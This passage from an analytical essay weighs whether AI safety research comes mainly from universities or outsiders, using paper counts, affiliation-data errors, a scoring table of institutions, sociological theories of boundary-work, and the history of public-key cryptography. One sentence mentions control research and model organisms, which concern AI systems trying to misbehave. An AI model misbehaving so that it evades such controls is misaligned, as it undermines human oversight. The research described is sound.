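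The universities had 795 of the remaining papers and the companies had 383. When Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting, the totals fell to 438 and 255, and the universities' share fell from 67% to 63%. By citations, though, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ranked above all six universities.

The 63% is the academic share among six universities and five companies that Strauss and colleagues chose in advance, not the academic share of the whole field. Their sample includes no nonprofit research groups, such as MIRI or Redwood Research. The figure also depends on how many universities and companies they chose, so adding another university would have raised it.

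A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classed 2,328 as safety papers. The compilers then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of the safety papers, roughly a quarter, were connected to at least one of them.

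The share of safety papers connected to a listed safety organisation fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in the first two conferences of 2026, while the number without a connection rose from 4 to 804. Leech had predicted that ordinary academic incentives could eventually produce more safety research than effective altruism does. The trend fits his prediction but doesn't prove it, because the 804 papers may include work by companies that weren't on the list. The list also includes Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, so a paper connected to a listed organisation can still be academic.

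Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of these papers, about 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund, another donor-backed grantmaker, comes next with 10. Conference papers on safety therefore show much less dependence on donors than FHI or CHAI did, although the compilers checked only the first part of each paper's acknowledgements.

### Errors in the affiliation data

Databases usually record a university but not the centre within it. The Observatory credits Berkeley with 412 articles over six years, or about 69 a year, but doesn't count CHAI's separately. Stuart Russell reported 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in the year to April 2023. If the Observatory counted all of them as Berkeley safety research, they would make up nearly half of a typical year's total. The true share is probably lower, because some CHAI papers are about other subjects and some CHAI students are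 not at Berkeley. Readers can't use these figures to exclude hybrid centres from the academic total or to compare them with their host departments.

Researchers with several employers cause a different problem. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one institution and gave priority to the eleven they were tracking. Under that rule, Owain Evans, who lists both Truthful AI and Berkeley, counts entirely as Berkeley. Truthful AI, the nonprofit he works for, would get no credit, even for research it had led. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI research in general, partly avoids such choices by putting papers with both university and company authors in a third category.

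The rule for choosing a lead institution can also determine which institution ranks first. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* ranks the MATS training programme first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the compilers credited a company only if its authors had led the paper, while a training programme could get credit from a mention in the acknowledgements. When they counted every affiliation, DeepMind had the most papers of any company, with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Other institutions therefore led about 65 of the papers that had DeepMind co-authors.

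Missing records can matter even more. OpenAlex, the public database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. They also noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did have, on all subjects, had 17,709 citations combined, so including the missing paper would have increased OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

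The Observatory's rankings have also been unstable. Google produced the most safety articles in its figures for 2018 to 2023, but ranked seventh in those for 2019 to 2024. Replacing one year of papers could hardly cause such a fall, so the affiliation records or the method of identifying safety articles probably changed. The Observatory warns that some articles lack affiliations and that its model makes mistakes.

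These counts leave out most forum posts and company reports. The 2026 count included only nine papers on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave, and five on model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Much of that work comes from nonprofits and companies that often publish elsewhere. Companies also keep some research private. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and cited a report that the company might be withholding work for competitive reasons.

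In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added papers from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites, to a collection of peer-reviewed work. The resulting sample of 1,780 safety papers includes research that their earlier review missed. However, it can't provide a fair estimate of the academic share, because the result would depend on which 35 laboratories and researchers they chose.

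### Effects of the definition

A study's definition of safety affects which institutions appear in it. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, call definitions the "main design decision" in their analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They had a language model put each paper into one category. The safety category contained 2,182 papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Work on making narrower systems robust went into a separate reliability category. Leech wanted to count this kind of neighbouring research, so the definition excludes most of the work that supports academia's claim to safety research, regardless of the researchers' affiliations.

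Including ethics research has the opposite effect. Of the 6,442 conference papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The full set is more than twice as large as the safety-only group. The academic share would probably also be higher, since Strauss and colleagues found that only the universities among their eleven institutions still paid attention to research on ethics and bias.

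### Which results depend on the classification?

Universities do a substantial part of AI safety research, however it is classified by employer. Leech thought they did a third of EA safety research, even without credit for neighbouring research. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, they also published more papers than the leading companies, whether each paper was counted whole or in fractions. Conference papers on safety have multiplied too. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The 2025 share was 6.1% in the LessWrong count, which used a different set of conferences.

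Other results reverse depending on how the research is classified or measured. Using Buck's figure, academia does 30% of the valuable work if university-based EA safety counts as EA, and 53% if it counts as academic. Universities lead by number of papers, while AI companies lead by citations. Google's and Microsoft's safety articles average more citations than those of any university in the Observatory's top ten, but IBM's and Amazon's don't, so only some companies have this advantage.

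The answer also depends on what a study counts as academic. Silva and Oduro describe the safety community as having developed mainly outside the academy, yet all 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared at academic conferences. That sample is entirely academic if judged by venue, regardless of who employed the researchers.

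## Is the distinction between academics and outsiders coherent?

Critics can object that the distinction between "academic" and "outsider" is vague, ambiguous, or useless. These objections are independent, so evidence for one may not support the others.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where even someone who knows all the facts can't say whether it applies. In 2016 Christiano was a Berkeley doctoral student who did a minority of his work elsewhere, partly at OpenAI. No exact number of hours turns a student with a company job into a company researcher who is also studying, but that doesn't mean there is no real difference between the two.

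That reasoning would also count a full-time company employee as a university researcher. If moving one hour of work a week from a university to a company can never change a full-time student's classification, then moving all forty hours, one at a time, can't either. The same argument would show that there is no difference between rich and poor, because a single pound never makes a poor person rich. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and they disagree about which step is wrong, but few accept the conclusion. Borderline cases leave some questions unanswered, but a distinction is incoherent only if people who apply it correctly, in a single sense, get contradictory answers.

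A word is ambiguous if it covers several distinctions. Leech could put FHI on both sides of his comparison because it was both donor-funded and part of a university.

A distinction can also be sharp but useless. We could easily sort researchers by whether they were born on an even or odd date, but we couldn't infer anything else about them from that. The academic label is useful only if people can use it to infer something else they want to know, such as who can end a researcher's job.

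### Seven cases and five criteria

The table scores seven cases on the five criteria of academic status, with an ordinary university department for comparison. "Yes" is worth one point and "partly" half a point.

| | Employer | Funder | Venue | Training | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary department | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| CHAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4½ |
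| CSER | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4½ |
| FHI | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3½ |
| Christiano in 2016 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | 2 |
| DeepMind's safety researchers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI after 2021 | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | 1½ |
| MIRI | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | 1 |

Some of these scores are debatable. CSER doesn't publish a breakdown of its income, so its funding score is the least certain. Christiano's venue score covers only the safety work he put on his blog and in a preprint, and his training score counts a doctorate he had nearly finished. DeepMind's researchers get full marks for venue because they regularly publish at conferences, though the company can hold papers back.

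Ten of the 35 scores are "partly", so the distinction is vague in a fair number of cases. FHI received three of the ten because it was funded by both donors and public agencies, it published in journals and on a blog, and Bostrom shared control of hiring with a faculty. More facts about FHI wouldn't settle whether it was "really" academic.

Each criterion clearly classifies DeepMind's researchers as either academics or outsiders, but different criteria give different results. The distinction is therefore ambiguous in their case, and people can fix this by saying which criterion they mean.

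Any rule that combines the criteria into a single verdict is somewhat arbitrary. None of the seven cases is academic if an organisation or person has to pass all five criteria, but all of them are if a partial pass on one is enough. Adding up the scores doesn't avoid this, since Christiano and DeepMind's researchers both score 2 but differ on three criteria.

The training and funding criteria do little to separate the seven cases, since nearly all the cases pass on training and none fully passes on funding. The employer and control criteria are more useful, and their scores match each other in every case except FHI.

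The distinction between academics and outsiders is useful for predicting who can stop a team from hiring, but much less useful for judging the team's work. When the governance team left Oxford, anyone who knew about the move could have predicted that Oxford's hiring freeze would no longer apply to the team, but not whether its research would get better or worse.

### Boundary-work

Sociologists have long studied how people distinguish science from other activities. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists persuade the public that science is unique, rather than what makes it unique. He used the term "boundary-work" to describe how they emphasise selected features of science to mark other activities as non-science, often to gain authority or money.

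Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and wanted more public support for science. When Tyndall argued against the Church, he described science as practical and based on observed facts. When he compared scientists with engineers, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing as culture, whatever its uses. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science has all of these features.

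People in AI safety also draw the line between academics and outsiders in different places for different audiences, as Gieryn would predict. Amodei and colleagues, writing for machine-learning researchers, grouped FHI and MIRI together as futurists. Oxford and MIRI each claimed part of the credit when they announced Armstrong's work with DeepMind. All three descriptions were defensible, and each suited the people who gave it.

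Gieryn expected boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, keep authority for itself by labelling rivals "pseudo" or "amateur", or avoid blame for how others use its work. He illustrates the exclusion of rivals with a dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe claimed that phrenology, the practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, was a science. Combe's opponents included the city's anatomists. He failed to get a university chair, and phrenologists were shut out of lecture halls and scientific meetings. Yet some phrenological ideas entered the accepted science of physiological psychology, while Combe stayed outside. Outsiders can therefore contribute ideas to a science that never accepts them as members, which is one reason not to judge their contribution by their status.

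The Edinburgh case differs from AI safety because Combe wanted to be let in, while many AI safety researchers outside universities avoid academic venues. Outsiders also draw their own boundaries, such as the Alignment Forum's membership rules.

Evidence of boundary-work also can't show that a distinction is false. Tyndall stood to gain from separating experiments from prayer, but they are still different. According to its publisher, Gieryn's later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science* finds no stable criteria that *absolutely* separate science from everything else. Criteria that work in most cases could still exist.

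### Boundary organisations

Some organisations work on both sides of a boundary. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepted that blurring the line between science and politics can lead to better policy, but worried that it could also create confusion or instability. He thought "boundary organisations" might help. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for such an organisation:

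1. It gives people opportunities to create things that both sides can use.
2. It involves people from both sides, as well as professionals who mediate between them.
3. It is separately accountable to each side.

One of their examples is the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research relevant to air-pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund it jointly, so it has to satisfy both.

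A hybrid centre has to satisfy both its university and its donors. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* could count as a journal article for Oxford and as progress on AI risk for a donor. A "boundary object", in Guston's terms, is something that different groups can each use for their own purposes. His example is a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority and a politician to measure productivity.

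By this account, a centre is in danger if it loses either side's support. FHI fits well, since its largest donor offered more money than it managed to spend, but the Faculty of Philosophy wouldn't renew its contracts. The explanation is close to circular, though, because Guston and colleagues define success as pleasing both sides. They also describe the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and had a good reputation on both sides. It was widely respected as politically neutral, but Congress still abolished it in 1995, mainly to save money.

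The theory is also weak here because it concerns science and politics, and Open Philanthropy chose its own aims rather than answering to voters as an elected government does. The NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund fits the theory better than FHI does, because a public agency chose the projects and was accountable for its choices.

### The triple helix

In a 2000 article, Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff described relations among universities, industry and government as a "triple helix". They distinguished three possible arrangements. Government can direct the other two, all three can stay largely separate, or they can overlap, with each sometimes doing another's job and hybrid organisations forming where they meet.

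They thought most countries were moving towards overlap, and they didn't expect the arrangements to become stable. If they were right, organisations that are hard to classify are a normal result of how research now works. DeepMind's conference papers and Berkeley's company-sponsored driving laboratory are both what the theory would predict.

Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff also argued that universities have a special advantage because each new generation of students brings new ideas and some students become inventors. By this reasoning, CHAI's doctoral students should have made it stronger than FHI. CHAI did outlast FHI, but the two differed in so many other ways that the comparison only weakly supports the argument.

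The main problem with applying the theory to AI safety is that it has no strand for philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy, which isn't a university, a company or a government. The donors in Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff's history are mainly the industrialists who founded and expanded American universities in the late nineteenth century. Many academics feared that these donors would hire and fire professors or decide which topics were acceptable. The physicist Henry Rowland promoted the ideal of pure research partly to keep such outside interests away.

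According to Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff, the planners of American research funding in the 1940s adapted peer review of grant proposals from the practices of foundations in the 1920s and 1930s. If they are right, one of the main signs of ordinary academic funding came from philanthropy.

For AI safety, it would be simpler to add philanthropy to the theory as a fourth strand than to count technology donors as part of industry, where they made their money. The theory's driving force is the expectation of profit, and Open Philanthropy didn't expect CHAI to make it money. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff allow that "profit" may mean different things to different participants, but if it can also mean the hope of preventing human extinction, the theory rules out very little.

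### Who invented public-key cryptography?

Cryptography has had a similar dispute, involving a government agency, a company and two universities. People who wanted to communicate secretly once had to agree on a secret key in advance. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement, so strangers can communicate securely over a line anyone can tap.

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he traces his idea for secret communication without a shared key to a 1944 report from Bell Telephone Laboratories by a writer he couldn't identify. The writer proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it. Ellis realised from this that a shared key was unnecessary if the receiver took part in the encryption.

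In January 1970 he wrote up a proof that this could work in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different method in January 1974 and a simpler one in August 1976. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who worked together at Stanford, published "New Directions in Cryptography" in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with the method now called RSA, after their initials.

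The secret and public methods match closely, as anyone can check. In Williamson's simpler method, two people openly agree on a base *x* and a number *q*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x*ᵃ is divided by *q*. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ, which becomes their shared key.

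Suppose *x* is 2, *q* is 13, and the secret numbers are 4 and 5. The first person computes 2⁴ = 16, divides by 13, and sends the remainder, 3. The second does the same with 2⁵ = 32 and sends 6. The first then computes 6⁴ = 1,296 and the second computes 3⁵ = 243. Both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 13. An eavesdropper who sees 3 and 6 could easily find the secrets here, but not if the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

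Ellis notes that Diffie and Hellman's method is identical, except that they required *q* to be prime. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. RSA turns a message *M* into the remainder when *M*ᵉ is divided by *N*, the product of two large primes, and Cocks used *N* as the exponent *e*.

Dated documents and matching mathematics did the most to settle the question of priority, and a rival's agreement helped. Campbell reported in a 1999 newspaper article, *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to a parallel invention. The historian Judith Field was less satisfied. GCHQ had put versions of the papers on its website but wouldn't supply copies of the originals, so nobody could rule out later changes. Baker (2016) noted in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* that GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in March 2016. That probably partly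 answers Field's objection, at least for Ellis's part.

The evidence is weaker for Williamson's simpler method. His report is dated only three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared, so his claim to have been well ahead of them depends on Ellis's statement that Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it up.

Both groups have received honours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography*, a plaque from the engineering society IEEE credits Ellis, Cocks and Williamson with finding the essential principles by 1975. According to History of Information, Diffie and Hellman received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for "the invention of public key cryptography". The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, has honoured both sides. One NSA page says the GCHQ researchers had "scooped" the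 others, and credits Ellis with the factoring method that he himself credited to Cocks. NSA's *Dr. Whitfield Diffie* credits Diffie with "joint invention" in 1975.

The honours conflict less if priority, development and uptake are credited separately. GCHQ has priority for the general idea and for a version of RSA, but researchers at Stanford and MIT did most to develop both and get people to use them. In the 1970s Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. As Campbell points out, a university researcher could have asked any expert in the world. An American who designed equipment for checking arms treaties first learned of digital signatures, a use of public-key methods, from *Scientific American*. By 1986 RSA was in monitoring devices around a Soviet nuclear test site.

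The important difference for settling priority was between secret and open work, so nobody had to decide whether GCHQ's mathematicians were academics. Even the word "published" was ambiguous, since Ellis used it for his 1970 proof, which appeared in an internal report.

In AI safety it is often easier to find out when someone published an idea, because LessWrong posts are public and dated, but it is harder to show that two people had the same idea. Omohundro and Bostrom, for example, both described the sub-goals of advanced machines in prose, so readers can disagree about how much their claims overlap. Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem is more like the cryptography case. His 2010 report contains a formula, and MIRI's later correction has the same basic structure, a difference between two expected values. Historians can therefore establish his priority for that method without deciding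 whether Armstrong, an Oxford researcher funded by donors, was an academic.

### Four ways to use the distinction

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI five years before FHI opened, which is the best evidence that outsiders came first. But academics had raised the general worry earlier, including Turing in a 1951 radio talk. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, published an influential essay on how humanity might survive the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to speed up that arrival.

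A defender could fairly reply that neither Turing nor Vinge built a research field around the danger. The defender would then have to give up the claim that outsiders had the idea first, but could more easily defend the claim that outsiders were the first to organise sustained work on it.

The case that universities did most of the work is strongest when work is measured by published papers and academics are defined by their employer. University researchers also developed inverse reinforcement learning and Q-learning, which later safety research relied on. The main objection is that paper counts favour the kind of work universities produce and leave out most forum posts. In cryptography, Diffie and Hellman's university research spread, while Williamson's work stalled because it was secret. That comparison supports open research, including research posted on LessWrong, more than it supports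 universities.

Others would drop the distinction altogether. They can point out that the governance team stayed much the same when it left Oxford, that Armstrong belonged to FHI and MIRI at once, and that historians of cryptography can date ideas without deciding who was an academic. They can also complain, with good reason, that people who don't really disagree end up arguing because of the words.

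The strongest objection to dropping the distinction is that MIRI and an ordinary university department differ on every criterion in the table, and completely on employer, funder and control. A department can award degrees and offer tenure, which MIRI can't, but MIRI's researchers can hire a colleague who left school early without a faculty's approval. Students choosing where to work and donors choosing whom to fund have good reason to care about these differences. Someone who wants to drop the word "academic" could describe each difference separately, but that is close to keeping the distinction and stating it by criterion.

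Stating the criterion takes only a few extra words. For example, Armstrong's 2010 report was academic by employer but not by venue. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute who employed him or where the report appeared.

A critic could object that five criteria give people more opportunities for boundary-work. A university that wants credit for DeepMind's research can classify it by venue, while a company that wants the same credit can classify it by employer. Naming the criterion doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see the choice and ask why someone made it. Some cases also remain vague. Christiano is still borderline by employer, and "mostly at Berkeley" describes him more accurately than "academic" or "outsider".

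The right criterion also depends on the question. Control is relevant to whether a manager could have blocked a paper, while judging whether a donor might have influenced it requires looking at the funder too. Venue gives some evidence of whether other researchers have checked the work, though peer reviewers rarely repeat an experiment. None of the criteria can show who had an idea first. Establishing that requires dated documents and a close comparison of their contents.
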